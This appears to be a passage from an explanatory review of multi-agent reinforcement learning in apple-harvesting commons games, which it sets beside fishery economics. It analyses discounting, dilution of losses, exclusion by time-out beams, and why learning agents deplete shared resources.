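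Rewards can also be shared unequally when the collective return is high. In *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, groups of agents designed to favour others' rewards earned about 1,553 in HarvestPatch, against 666 for groups designed to prefer equal rewards. But the first groups scored only 0.29 on equality, against 0.97 for the second, because a few agents collected most of the apples that the others left. The paper therefore also compares median returns.

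Fines also distort the collective return. Each successful fine lowers it by 51 but removes no apples, so a group can keep its orchard in good condition and still score poorly. Hughes and colleagues separately report the number of apples eaten in Harvest.

Guo and colleagues add a more direct measure, the number of apples left on the map. This measure can also be misleading, because agents that pick nothing score very well on it. On the open map, agents designed to favour others' rewards left about 38 apples and earned a return of about 255, while agents that all received the group's total reward left about 24 but earned about 420.

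### Checking that the game is a dilemma

The rules suggest, but don't prove, that individual and group interests conflict. To test this, researchers need cooperators and defectors that can play together in every possible mix, so that they can draw the two lines of a Schelling diagram. The game is too complex for anyone to work out the ideal policies by hand, and each research group has found its own way to produce them.

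As the previous section noted, Harvest passes the test when Hughes and colleagues bar the cooperators from picking apples where few are left. But these cooperators cannot respond to what the others do. They spare the last apples in a patch even when a defector is about to take them, and even at the final step, when sparing them helps nobody. A more flexible cooperator might lose less to defectors, so the diagram probably overstates how much a sensible cooperator gives up, though the paper does not test this.

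Perolat and colleagues had drawn diagrams for the commons game a year earlier, but they divided the players by whether they used the time-out beam. Late in training, after 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others used it, so the only equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. The group earned the most in total when five used it.

This is a conflict between individual and group interests, but it concerns fighting rather than over-picking. It is also hard to call every use of the beam defection, because the group did better with five users than with none. The diagram also changed during training. After 500 episodes, each additional agent that gave up the beam lowered the returns of all the others. By 3,000 episodes, once more than five agents had given it up, each additional one raised the returns of agents that still used it and lowered the returns of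 those that didn't. The payoffs depend on what the agents have learned, so a diagram from one stage of training may not describe the next.

Guo and colleagues trained their cooperators in groups where every agent received the group's total reward, and their defectors in groups where each agent received only its own. They then mixed the two kinds and averaged the results over 30 episodes. On the open map, the return was 67 in groups of only defectors and 420 in groups of only cooperators. The returns were 71 and 338 on the closed map, and 69 and 342 on the partnership map.

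The mixed groups showed fear on all three maps, meaning that an agent did better by defecting if some of the others were defecting. If all the others cooperated, however, it did better by cooperating too, which is the pattern of a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On the open map, a single defector was enough to ruin the others' returns because it tended to take the last apple in each patch. The cooperators made this worse by picking even less when a defector was around. On the closed map, ruining the others' returns took more than one defector, since a defector that had stripped one room had to find the entrance to the other before doing more damage.

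The absence of greed may be partly due to how these defectors learned. They trained among other selfish agents, in orchards where apples soon ran out, so they had little opportunity to learn how to exploit a restrained group. A cleverer defector might keep every patch alive while taking more than its share. To look for one, researchers could fix the policies of six cooperators and train a seventh agent only for its own reward. If that agent learned to earn more than a cooperator, the game would contain greed.

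Altmann and colleagues reduce the question to a two-player payoff table, as Leibo and colleagues did for Gathering. The payoffs are average rewards per step.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Defect | 0.9 | 0.06 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, with both greed and fear as motives to defect. Joint cooperation gives each player five times the payoff of joint defection. A cooperator who faces a defector spends most of the time stunned, and the penalty of 0.01 per step brings its average payoff just below zero.

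Here, though, defecting means both stunning the other player and picking without restraint, while cooperating means not stunning and sometimes waiting for apples to regrow. The table cannot separate the effect of stunning from the effect of unrestrained picking. Much of the temptation to defect may come from having the orchard to oneself, as in Gathering. A lone defector is unlikely to be destroying the orchard quickly, since it keeps collecting about 0.9 apples per step.

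The two cooperators in this table also earn less together than a defector and its victim do, 0.6 per step compared with 0.89. If the players took turns stunning each other, each would average about 0.45, about 50% more than they get from steady cooperation. The table therefore fails the two-player condition 2R > T + S and the requirement of Willis and colleagues that the group's total rise whenever a player switches to cooperation. It still satisfies the looser conditions that Hughes and colleagues set for any number of players. Two cooperators who waited less, or who divided the orchard between them, might earn enough to meet the stricter conditions too.

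## When taking now is the best choice: patience, horizon and number of users

A small patch of the orchard is simple enough to solve by hand, unlike the whole orchard. Suppose four growing spots form a two-by-two square with no other apples in range, and apples regrow at the rates Hughes and colleagues use in Harvest. Three spots hold apples and the fourth is empty. A player who knows the rules can pick all three apples now or leave them to produce more.

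### One patch, worked out

All four spots lie within two squares of each other, so the empty spot has three neighbours and a new apple appears there with probability 0.05 per step. A player who always leaves three apples and picks each fourth one earns 0.05 apples a step on average. A player who strips the patch earns 3 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, the value of waiting is

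0.05γ + 0.05γ² + 0.05γ³ + … = 0.05γ/(1−γ)

With a discount factor of γ, a patch that yields 0.05 apples a step from the next step on is worth 0.05γ/(1−γ) apples now. A sole owner should wait if this exceeds 3, the number of apples left standing, which requires γ to be above 60/61, or about 0.984. The patch takes 60 steps to grow three apples, so the owner has to look about that far ahead.

Now suppose five players share the new apples equally, so that each earns 0.01 a step. If one player strips the patch while the others hold back, it gets all three apples. If all five hold back indefinitely, each earns a discounted total of 0.01γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 3 only if γ is above 300/301, or about 0.997. Each player now has to wait 300 steps to collect as many apples as it could have taken at once.

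| Discount factor | Sole owner waits | One of five waits | Either strips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 9.99 | 3 |
| None, over 1,000 steps | about 50 | about 10 | 3 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, even a sole owner should strip the patch. At 0.99, the default in many of these experiments, a sole owner should wait, but an agent sharing the patch with four others should still strip it. Stripping is the right choice for that agent given its discounting, although without discounting it gives up about 10 apples to get 3.

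Perolat and colleagues write that a lone agent that depletes its resource could always do better by showing more restraint. In this patch, that is true at γ = 0.99, their default, but not at 0.9, which they also tried. Whether restraint is better also depends on how fast apples regrow. At Melting Pot's rates, an apple with three neighbours regrows half as often, which raises the owner's threshold to about 0.992, so even a sole owner with γ = 0.99 would do better to strip the patch.

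These sums leave out the rest of the orchard, as well as fines and time-outs. Stripping takes at least three steps, so it is worth slightly less than 3. Waiting is also worth less if the fourth apple goes uncollected for a while, as it may. The sums assume equal sharing, but a player who stands closest to the patch might take most of the new apples without harming it.

The comparison also leaves out intermediate plans. An owner could pick one apple now and keep two, which yields 0.04 a step from then on. This beats stripping the patch when γ is above about 0.980, and it beats keeping three when γ is below about 0.990. An owner with γ = 0.99 is almost indifferent between keeping two (4.96) and keeping three (4.95). If the patch is shared by five and the others go on picking only new growth, a sharer gains by taking the third apple at any γ below about 0.998, compared with 0.990 for the owner.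 Some players who are too patient to strip the patch would therefore still thin it out.

### Impatience, dilution and distrust

Three things can make stripping the best choice, and each calls for a different remedy. To examine them separately, suppose again that the five sharers can only strip the patch or keep three apples standing.

Below γ = 0.984, impatience alone makes taking now the best choice. If all five strip the patch together, each gets 0.6 apples on average, which each values more than its share of the later growth. An agreement to hold back would make all of them worse off by their own valuation, as with the impatient crews in the bay. Only greater patience or faster regrowth would change their choice.

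When γ is between 0.984 and 0.997, the dilemma arises because a player who holds back bears the whole loss but receives only a fifth of the benefit. At γ = 0.99, each player gets 0.99 if all five hold back and 0.6 if all five strip, so they all prefer joint restraint. But a player who strips alone gets 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a player would still do better by stripping even if they completely trusted the others to hold back.

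In *Harvesting the Commons*, Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger describe sharing a resource as having the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the patch, one of five sharers with γ = 0.99 faces the same choice as a sole owner with γ of about 0.952. Sharing therefore shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 21.

*Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1996) finds something similar in a fishery where n users catch fish continuously. When the stock is productive enough, the game has infinitely many equilibria in which each user's catch depends only on the current stock. In all the equilibria Sorger constructs, the stock ends up below even the level a sole owner would keep if they discounted the future n times as fast. Suppose a fish stock grows by x(1−x) per year, where x is the stock as a fraction of its unfished size, and the discount rate is 10 per cent.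 The efficient long-run stock is then 45 per cent of the unfished size, but with two users it ends up below 40 per cent. The stock can stay close to the efficient level for an arbitrarily long time before it falls, so a long period in which it looks healthy does not show that a shared fishery is safe.

When γ is above 0.997, a player who expects the others to hold back should hold back too, because its own share of the growth is worth more than three apples. But if the others will strip the patch, no apples will be left to regrow, so waiting earns nothing at any γ, while joining them earns 0.6. Above 0.997, the game is therefore a stag hunt, in which the only reason to defect is distrust. Perolat and colleagues make the same point about the commons in general: even an agent that recognises the trap cannot change the outcome by holding back alone. Guo and colleagues also measured a stag hunt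 pattern in the undiscounted returns of trained agents on Melting Pot's open map.

Even a small risk that others will defect can undo the effect of patience. Suppose a perfectly patient sharer believes that at each step there is a small chance, h, that somebody else will strip the patch. It should value future apples as if its discount factor were 1−h. Once h exceeds about 1 in 300, it does better by stripping the patch first. With four other players, that threshold corresponds to a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 per step for each of them.

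In Sorger's fishery, a race to catch everything as fast as possible is an equilibrium if there are enough users or if they are impatient enough. If users' appetite for very large catches is strong enough, the race is also an equilibrium when each user can fish fast enough. Bigger boats can therefore make the race an equilibrium without removing the equilibria in which some stock survives. The same fleet, with the same patience, may then preserve the stock or wipe it out, depending on what each crew expects the others to do.

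In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, Barfuss, Donges and colleagues model climate action, where the outcome depends jointly on time preference, the severity of a collapse and the number of actors. In the patch, too, whether a given γ makes players patient enough depends on how many of them share the apples and what they expect of each other.

### A fishery shared by two countries

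Economists worked out the effect of dilution long before researchers trained agents to pick apples. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that fish the same stock every year, each aware that both catches affect it. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) gives the solution for two identical countries.

If the stock at the start of a year is x and the countries catch c₁ and c₂, the next year's stock is (x − c₁ − c₂)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The stock is measured in units chosen so that it settles at 1 without fishing. Each country values a year's catch at its logarithm, so an extra tonne matters more when the catch is small. Each country also discounts later years by a factor of γ per year.

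A planner seeking the best outcome for both countries would have them catch a combined share of 1 − αγ of the stock every year. If each country instead does the best it can for itself, given how the other fishes, they always catch a larger combined share, 2(1 − αγ)/(2 − αγ). The results for α = 0.5 are as follows.

| γ | Planner's share of stock | Two rivals' share | Long-run stock, planner | Long-run stock, rivals |
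|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 86% | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 52.5% | 69% | 0.475 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 50.5% | 67% | 0.495 | 0.33 |
| Approaching 1 | 50% | 67% | 0.50 | 0.33 |

At γ = 0.95, the rivals take a larger share of a smaller stock. In the long run they catch about 0.21 a year between them, against 0.25 under the planner, a loss of 14 per cent. The loss grows with the number of countries. Five countries take a combined share of 85 per cent and catch 0.13 a year in the long run, about half of what the planner would get.

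Patient rivals take a smaller share of the stock than impatient ones, but still more than the planner. As γ rises from 0.5 towards 1, the rivals' share falls from 86 to 67 per cent and their stock more than doubles. The planner's share falls faster, so the rivals overfish more relative to what would be best for them. They take 14 per cent more than the planner at γ = 0.5 and 33 per cent more as γ approaches 1.

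The reason is that each country's catch rises with the stock. At γ = 0.95, a rival takes about 34 per cent of the stock it finds. If one country leaves extra fish in the sea, the rival takes about a third of the resulting growth next year, and again the year after. The first country therefore can't get the full benefit of its own restraint, however patient it is.

Amir and Nannerup show how much depends on this reaction by considering two countries that must commit at the start to a fixed catch for every future year, whatever happens to the stock. The equilibrium then matches the planner's solution exactly because, with the other country's catches fixed, each country bears the whole later loss from any extra fish it takes and keeps the whole gain from any it spares. They suggest that a regulator could ask fishers to submit such plans and penalise anyone who departs from them. The result requires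 that countries affect each other only through the stock, and not, for example, through the price of fish. It also requires everyone to know how the stock will grow, which nobody did for the northern cod.

In this version of the fishery the stock never dies out, because a very small stock grows extremely fast relative to its size. Amir and Nannerup also consider a stock that multiplies by a fixed factor each year. Their text assigns the resulting growth factors to the wrong cases, but the correct ones follow from the harvest shares. With γ = 0.95, the stock keeps growing under a planner if the fish left in the sea grow by more than about 5 per cent a year. The threshold rises to about 10.5 per cent with two rivals and about 26 per cent with five. A stock that grows by 8 per cent would therefore increase indefinitely under a planner but shrink towards zero under two rivals.

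### Equilibria that do not deplete

Selfish users don't always take too much, even when they can't remember and punish each other's past behaviour. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, show this for fisheries like Levhari and Mirman's, in equilibria where each user's catch depends only on the current stock. In one example, the users take less than would be best for them. But these equilibria are always inefficient, meaning that some other pattern of catches would give the users higher payoffs. A healthy stock therefore doesn't prove that its users have solved their dilemma, since they may be catching too little.

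The patch shows how users without memory can protect a stock. Suppose all five players leave three apples standing and pick only the fourth, but strip the patch as soon as they see fewer than three. Nobody has to remember who took what, because everyone can see that an apple is missing. Taking just the third apple no longer benefits a player, since the others will immediately take the rest. For γ above about 0.997, these policies form an equilibrium that preserves the patch. The threat is credible because each player does best to join in once the others start stripping.

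This equilibrium is as good for the group as any, so Dutta and Sundaram's result about inefficiency does not hold for the patch, where apples come only as whole units. But the equilibrium is fragile, because a player who walks onto the third apple by accident sets off the same collapse as one who takes it deliberately.

Whether self-interested users deplete a stock can depend on γ alone, as in the patch. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculate that four self-interested users of a scarce energy reserve would deplete it at γ = 0.90 but sustain it at 0.95 and 0.99.

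### Threats that sustain restraint

Players who can observe and remember each other's catches have more ways to enforce restraint. The folk theorem of repeated games says, roughly, that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold it to. They do this by threatening to punish anyone who deviates. The theorem assumes that players face the same game in every round. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* recounts that Dutta extended it in 1995 to games in which the players' actions change a stock.

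In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) applied such threats to Levhari and Mirman's fishery. Under grim trigger, both countries keep to the planner's catch unless one deviates, after which they return permanently to rival fishing. Without this threat, they cannot sustain the planner's catch at any γ. Whether the threat works depends on α and γ. Amir and Nannerup print the condition with an error in one logarithm. A fresh derivation shows that, for α = 0.5, the threat works for two countries if γ is at least about 0.55.

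That figure is encouraging, but it owes a good deal to the logarithm. Because a country in this model gains little from a very large catch, a single year of cheating is not worth much. In Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, users sell their fish at a fixed price, so a glut is more tempting. Fishing costs rise as the stock thins out. The users share the profits equally until one of them cheats by fishing the stock down to the point where another fish would cost more to catch than it sells for. From the next year on, all the others fish it down as well. Cooperation survives if the number of users, N, satisfies

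N < γ/(1−γ) × (group's yearly loss if cooperation ends) / (cheater's one-off gain)

Each extra user makes cheating more attractive, because the cheater keeps the whole gain but bears only 1/N of the loss. For a stock that is cheap to fish and can grow by at most 20 per cent a year, the largest number of users at which cheating does not pay is 2 at γ = 0.9, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Raising the maximum growth to 50 per cent roughly doubles these numbers, because a collapse then destroys more future catch.

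The same inequality applies to the patch, where taking now gains 3 apples and loses 0.05 apples per step. Restraint is the better choice for a single user at γ = 0.99 and for up to sixteen users at γ = 0.999. Within these limits, depletion is enough to deter users from taking now, without retaliation.

The speed of the response also matters. If a cheater in the patch can take only one apple before the other four rush in, it gets that apple and, on average, 0.4 of the remaining two. This lowers the gain from cheating from 3 to 1.4 and the threshold for the five sharers from 0.997 to about 0.993. Hannesson assumes that a year passes before anyone notices the cheating. He also finds that the punishment only has to last long enough to cancel the gain, after which the cheater has a chance to return to the agreement.

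Hannesson is fairly optimistic about a few neighbouring countries that share a stock inside their 200-mile zones, provided their costs are similar. If one fleet can fish more cheaply than the others, it gains more from a depleted stock, and the largest group that can sustain cooperation shrinks to little more than two. He is much less hopeful about fishing beyond the 200-mile line, where any number of boats may arrive, as European fleets did for the northern cod.

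He finds that cooperation is more likely when fish move slowly between countries' waters. Each country then bears more of the effect of its own fishing, so its position is closer to that of a sole owner, or of a player who holds a walled room in Common Harvest.

### A known final step

Most Common Harvest episodes have a fixed end, but this changes very little for a sole owner of the patch. An owner who does not discount leaves three apples unpicked until the last few steps, then picks them and finishes with about 53 apples. Hannesson makes the same point about a fishery run for its users' joint benefit, where the best policy stays the same until the final year.

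If five players share a patch and know when the game will end, even perfectly patient players can end up stripping it at the first step. At the last step, everyone does best to grab what is there, so each expects 0.6 apples. One step earlier, a player who holds back expects 0.01 from new growth and 0.6 from the final scramble, while a player who strips the patch at once gets 3. All five therefore strip the patch at that step too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Each player ends up with 0.6 apples, when holding back until the end would have given each about 10.6.

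The argument is familiar from the prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. It rests on the strong assumption that every player is sure all the others will follow the reasoning through a thousand steps. But it shows that the figure of 10 apples for an undiscounted game depends on the others holding back, which rational players with a fixed end date cannot easily guarantee.

A final year does much less harm in Levhari and Mirman's fishery when no threats are involved, because each country wants to leave some fish for next year whatever the other does. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the two rivals take the whole stock in the last year, 81 per cent the year before and 74 per cent the year before that. Further from the end, they take close to their usual 69 per cent. Cave's agreement, however, would unravel like the one in the patch. Neither country can be punished after the last year,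 so both fish as rivals in that year. They then have nothing to threaten each other with in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

An uncertain ending avoids this problem. If the game has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping after each step, a player who does not otherwise discount should value later apples as if γ were 0.999. Waiting is then worth about 10 apples to each of the five sharers at every step, while stripping the patch is still worth only 3. Restraint can again be an equilibrium, although a player who expects the others to strip the patch should still strip it first.

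## What self-interested learners do, and why

A player who knows the regrowth rates can calculate when to leave an apple unpicked. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained had to learn everything from experience, including that apples are worth picking. When twelve of them learned together, they first stripped the orchard, and later kept it alive by knocking each other out of the game.

Each agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), the same kind of learner as in Gathering, which estimates the discounted return from each action. After every step, the learning program compares its estimate for the action just taken with

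reward just received + γ × highest estimate for the next view

and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. The agents chose at random at first. By the end of training they took a random action one time in ten, and otherwise the action with the highest estimate.

### One agent alone

Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent on a small map, where a player moving at random sometimes picks every apple and so ends its own supply. The agent's return rose steadily during training, and by the end the agent followed a nearly optimal route around the apples without exhausting them.

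A lone agent still has to learn from delayed consequences, because picking too many apples reduces growth many steps later. Trial and error can evidently overcome this delay, at least on a small map, where an agent that strips the apples has nothing to pick for the rest of the episode and so meets the consequences often and quickly. On a large map, it could move on to the next patch and might never return to the bare ground. Being alone also removed two difficulties at once, since no other agents shared the losses from the agent's picking or changed their behaviour while it learned.

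### Twelve agents together

The main experiment put twelve agents on a large open map. For roughly the first 900 episodes, apples stayed plentiful. The agents wandered and picked whatever apples they came across, and their total harvest was close to its peak. They gradually learned to head for places with many apples. They also learned that firing the time-out beam brought no benefit, and soon stopped using it. The random actions built into the training may have prolonged this stage, because an agent that acts at random picks apples inefficiently, regardless of what it has learned.

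Around episode 900 the harvest began to fall steeply. Every agent now picked as fast as it could, and the apples had no time to regrow. At the worst point, the orchard was bare by about step 500, and the agents collected fewer than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they moved at random.

The recovery began at about episode 1,500, when agents learned that hitting a rival while apples are scarce leaves more for themselves. As training continued, they also fired when apples were less scarce. The number of agents in play at any one time fell, while the total harvest and sustainability rose until both were slightly above their original levels. Perolat and colleagues call the three phases naivety, tragedy and maturity.

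### Why better pickers harvested less

A made-up example shows how an agent can get better at picking apples while everyone's return falls. An orchard starts with 600 apples, the most it can hold, and regrows up to two per step until it is bare, after which it regrows none. A clumsy agent picks one apple every eight steps, and a skilled agent picks one every two. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

| Group | Apples picked per step | Orchard lasts | Return of each clumsy agent | Return of each skilled agent |
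|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 clumsy | 1.5 | whole episode | 125 | – |
| 11 clumsy, 1 skilled | 1.875 | whole episode | 125 | 500 |
| 1 clumsy, 11 skilled | 5.625 | about 166 steps | 21 | 83 |
| 12 skilled | 6 | 150 steps | – | 75 |

The first agent to become skilled quadruples its return and harms nobody, because the orchard still regrows as fast as it is harvested. The others have the same reason to improve. Once all twelve are skilled, each earns 75, less than when all were unskilled. But an agent that goes back to its old pace earns only 21, so its own rewards give it no reason to slow down.

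In the real game, skill does further damage because the agents learn to seek out dense clusters of apples, where new apples grow fastest. A skilled group therefore tends to use up the most productive parts of the orchard first.

This is why a rising or falling return is a poor measure of how well an agent is learning. In most single-player games, a falling return would suggest that training had gone wrong. Here, returns fell because each agent was getting better at what its own rewards encouraged, and together the agents harvested the orchard faster than it could recover.

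### Recovery by exclusion

Suppose that at any moment eight of the twelve skilled agents in the invented orchard are out of the game. The other four pick two apples a step, apples regrow as fast as they are picked, and the group collects 2,000 apples in an episode. Keeping eight agents out takes about one successful hit every three steps if each time-out lasts 25 steps. No agent has learned restraint, since those still in play pick as fast as they can.

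Perolat and colleagues explain the recovery the same way, and they tested this explanation by training the agents with the beam disabled. Final sustainability was considerably lower than in the main experiment, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended. If the agents had recovered by learning to spare apples, removing the beam should have mattered much less. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also attribute the recovery to the exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

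The agents fired the beam more as the orchard recovered, which makes it less likely that the beam worked as a punishment that taught them not to over-pick. Agents that successfully deter one another have little need to fire.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over part of the map, kept the others out and collected more apples than they did while covering less ground. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map of apples, while apples kept growing inside the guarded area.

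Perolat and colleagues take this as evidence that an owner harvests sustainably, in line with the economic argument for private property. They may be right, but the guarded apples may have survived only because one agent picks much more slowly than eleven, and they had designed this map so that a single agent could not strip it. The lone agent on the small map is better evidence that learners can acquire restraint, because even an agent moving at random could exhaust the supply there.

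Exclusion also affects who gets the apples. When all twelve agents could fire and each region of the map had only one entrance, the first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the rewards for a long time. Where the four regions were equally productive, the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes eventually lost its advantage. On a map where one region had denser apples, the other agents never caught up. With three entrances to each region, or no walls, learning first brought no advantage.

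All these agents had the same abilities, so the inequality came from chance differences in how soon they learned, which the walls then amplified.

The agents also fought more than was best for the group. In the Schelling diagram from late in training, every agent gained by using the beam, although the group did best when seven of the twelve did not use it. The new equilibrium preserved the orchard but left some of the possible harvest uncollected.

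### Recovery with other learning methods

The collapse has proved easier to reproduce than the recovery. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) repeats the experiment with two learning methods, DQN and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). With DQN, the harvest again collapsed and gradually recovered, but the agents took many more training steps to reach stable behaviour than with PPO. The PPO agents settled into over-picking and did not recover, and changing the training settings made no difference.

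DQN stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO learns only from its recent play, and the paper suggests that this difference matters. Another possible explanation is that DQN agents never stop taking some random actions, so they keep hitting rivals by accident and can notice the benefit. A PPO agent that finds no use for the beam early in training may almost stop firing it, and then has little chance to discover that the beam becomes useful once apples are scarce.

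DQN doesn't guarantee a recovery either. In Wu and Silva's version of Harvest, ten self-interested DQN agents had a time-out beam, but their returns peaked early in training and then declined. Hughes and colleagues trained self-interested agents in Harvest with a third method, A3C, and those agents also failed to reach a good outcome for the group. Exclusion could not have helped them, because that version has fines instead of time-outs.

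Walls help only if agents learn to use them. Guo and colleagues trained self-interested PPO agents on the map where each room has one entrance. The agents earned barely more than on the open map and left fewer than two apples on average. If some of them had learned to guard a room and harvest it carefully, both the return and the number of surviving apples should have been higher.

### The learning signal from a single apple

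To learn restraint, an agent has to discover that picking a particular apple loses more apples than it gains. In the two-by-two square from the previous section, with three apples standing, the empty spot fills with probability 0.05 per step at the commons game's rates. If the agent picks one of the three, two spots are empty, and each fills with probability 0.01 per step. The square then takes about 50 steps on average to return to three apples. In that time, a group that kept three standing and picked only the new ones would have collected about 2.5 apples.

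Picking the third apple therefore earns 1 now and loses 2.5 later. The reward arrives immediately and every time. The loss consists of apples that never appear, so the agent never receives a bad result.

Chance makes the loss even harder to notice. There is a 36 per cent chance that nothing grows on the square within 20 steps even if the agent spares the apple, and a 33 per cent chance that something does even if the agent picks it. The agent therefore needs many similar experiences before the difference in averages becomes clear.

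Most of the loss also falls on others. If twelve agents share the new growth equally, each loses about 0.21 of the 2.5 apples. Discounting reduces each agent's loss further. The table gives the later loss from picking the third apple, assuming that everyone then leaves the square alone until it has three apples again. The immediate gain is 1 in every case.

| Discount factor | Loss to a sole owner | Loss to one of twelve sharers |
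|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 1.66 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

A sole owner with γ = 0.99 should spare the apple, but to learn this it has to detect the loss of 1.66 from picking, despite the randomness. One of twelve sharers would still do better by picking, even with a perfect estimate of the loss. Better learning would therefore help the owner show restraint, but would only make a sharer more certain that it should pick.

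The way a DQN learns makes the owner's task harder still. The program updates each estimate from the reward at that step and the estimate for the next view, so information about a loss 50 steps away has to pass back through a long series of estimates, each with its own error. The network can shorten this process by treating similar views alike, for example by learning that all views with few apples lead to low returns. But it must also learn that its own picking turns a good view into a poor one.

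An agent that leaves a thinned patch may never see the consequences, because it sees only part of the orchard. Its network chooses each action from the current view alone. If the agent returns to bare ground, nothing in that view shows whether it, a rival or several agents took the apples.

Restraint is also hard to discover by accident. An agent can learn from a single random step that picking an apple gives a reward of 1, but to learn the value of leaving one, it may have to avoid picking it for dozens of steps in a row. Agents often do this at the start of training, when they wander at random. Once an agent prefers picking and acts at random only a tenth of the time, it will almost never leave a nearby apple alone for that long.

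The value of sparing an apple also depends on whether the other agents spare it, and their behaviour changes throughout training. While they move at random, the apple may last long enough to produce more. Once they have learned to pick efficiently, one of them soon takes it. An agent that then learns that sparing apples gains it nothing is right about the agents it is playing with, but it has lost the chance to learn what would happen if they all held back.

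Hughes and colleagues write that learning how short-term actions affect long-term results is error-prone and highly variable. In their experiments, extra reward signals that encouraged cooperation lost their benefit when the researchers delayed them.

Discounting also biases how agents assign credit. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) points out that discounting gives actions close to a reward a stronger learning signal than earlier ones, however little they contributed. In the orchard, the step onto an apple gets nearly all the credit for it. The decision a hundred steps earlier to leave the neighbouring apples unpicked gets much less, although without that decision there might have been no apple to pick.

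### Patient and impatient agents

Perolat and colleagues also mixed agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 in different proportions and plotted what each kind earned at the end of training. They published the diagram without discussing it, and did not say whether patience protects the orchard.

The table above suggests that greater patience changes the best choice for the sole owner of a patch but not for any of twelve agents sharing one. Each of the twelve gives up 0.03 later apples to gain 1 now at γ = 0.9, and 0.14 at γ = 0.99. More and less patient agents may differ more in how they use the beam, as in Gathering, where more patient agents fired more often. A clearer test of whether patience leads to restraint would compare whole groups at each discount factor with the beam disabled.

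Patience does matter for a lone player. *Melting Pot 2.0* notes that such a player has no incentive to take the last apple in a patch, except near the end of the episode. This is true if the player values rewards equally throughout the episode, but not if its discount factor is γ = 0.9. At Melting Pot's regrowth rates, the next apple takes more than 80 steps on average to appear, even with twelve empty growing spots within range of the last one, so the player does better to eat the apple it has.

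### Slow consequences and shared consequences

The lone agent on the small map learned restraint, but the twelve agents on the large map did not. The two experiments differ in both the map and the number of agents, so they cannot show by themselves which difficulty was decisive.

Willis and colleagues trained one PPO agent in a single Commons Harvest orchard, then added others one at a time until there were seven. Each stage lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the whole process five times. The total harvest was highest with one agent. With two to four agents, all five runs maintained good harvests, but with five or more the harvest collapsed because the agents picked the apples quickly and left nothing to regrow.

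The agents in the larger groups had already been able to learn how the orchard works, so they probably didn't over-pick out of ignorance of the slow consequences. Willis and colleagues instead point to dilution. With five agents, each one's share of the later loss was small enough to make over-picking tempting. The group size at which this happens presumably depends on the map, since larger or faster-growing patches would support more pickers.

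In a further test, seven agents that had learned to harvest alone were put straight into one orchard. They did not settle into cooperation either. Sparing apples, as they had learned to do, no longer benefited them once the others could take whatever they left.

Adding agents changes how losses are shared, but it also lets the group pick faster and makes each agent's surroundings less predictable. Changing the rewards while keeping the number of agents fixed avoids these side effects. The groups that Guo and colleagues trained for their Schelling diagrams allow this comparison. Each had seven PPO agents, which received their own rewards in the selfish groups (individual reward) and the group's total in the cooperative groups (common reward).

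| Map | Return, individual reward | Return, common reward | Apples left, individual reward | Apples left, common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 | 420 | 0.9 | 23.7 |
| Closed | 71 | 338 | 1.7 | 17.6 |
| Partnership | 69 | 342 | 1.4 | 17.8 |

Under common reward, the apples grew back just as slowly and randomly, and each agent still learned alongside six others. If anything, it was harder for an agent to learn which of its actions increased its reward, because that reward now included the others' apples. Yet the return on the open map was more than six times as high. Slow consequences alone therefore cannot explain why the individually rewarded agents stripped the orchard.

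The arithmetic of a single patch supports the same conclusion. When agents receive a common reward, each is in the position of a sole owner, who can do best by holding back even when several self-interested agents sharing the patch would each do better to strip it.

The individually rewarded agents also earned almost exactly the same return in every training run, varying by no more than 1 on any of the three maps, as one would expect if the agents in each run learned to quickly strip the same starting stock. Under common reward, returns varied by 17 to 35 between runs, so the agents were less consistent in how well they managed a living orchard.

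It is less settled whether a single selfish agent does best by stripping the orchard. Willis and colleagues mixed selfish and cooperative policies in groups of seven, and the selfish policy earned more whatever the others did. Guo and colleagues found that a lone defector among cooperators did worse than it would have by cooperating. Willis and colleagues' selfish agents had first learned to harvest alone, which may have made them better at exploiting a healthy orchard. The studies also trained their cooperators differently, so the conflicting results may be due more to the particular policies than to the game.

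Agents can still perform poorly under a common reward. When Willis and colleagues gave each of seven agents the group's total reward, the seven together collected less than one agent had collected alone. Every agent would therefore have received more if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested. Willis and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating agents that learn independently.

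Externality Mushrooms, another game from the same study, shows a failure to learn slow consequences when self-interest is not the obstacle. Five players eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives a reward of 1 to the player who eats it. A green one gives 2, divided equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and each player gets a share when others later eat green ones. Over a whole episode, even a selfish player generally does better by eating green.

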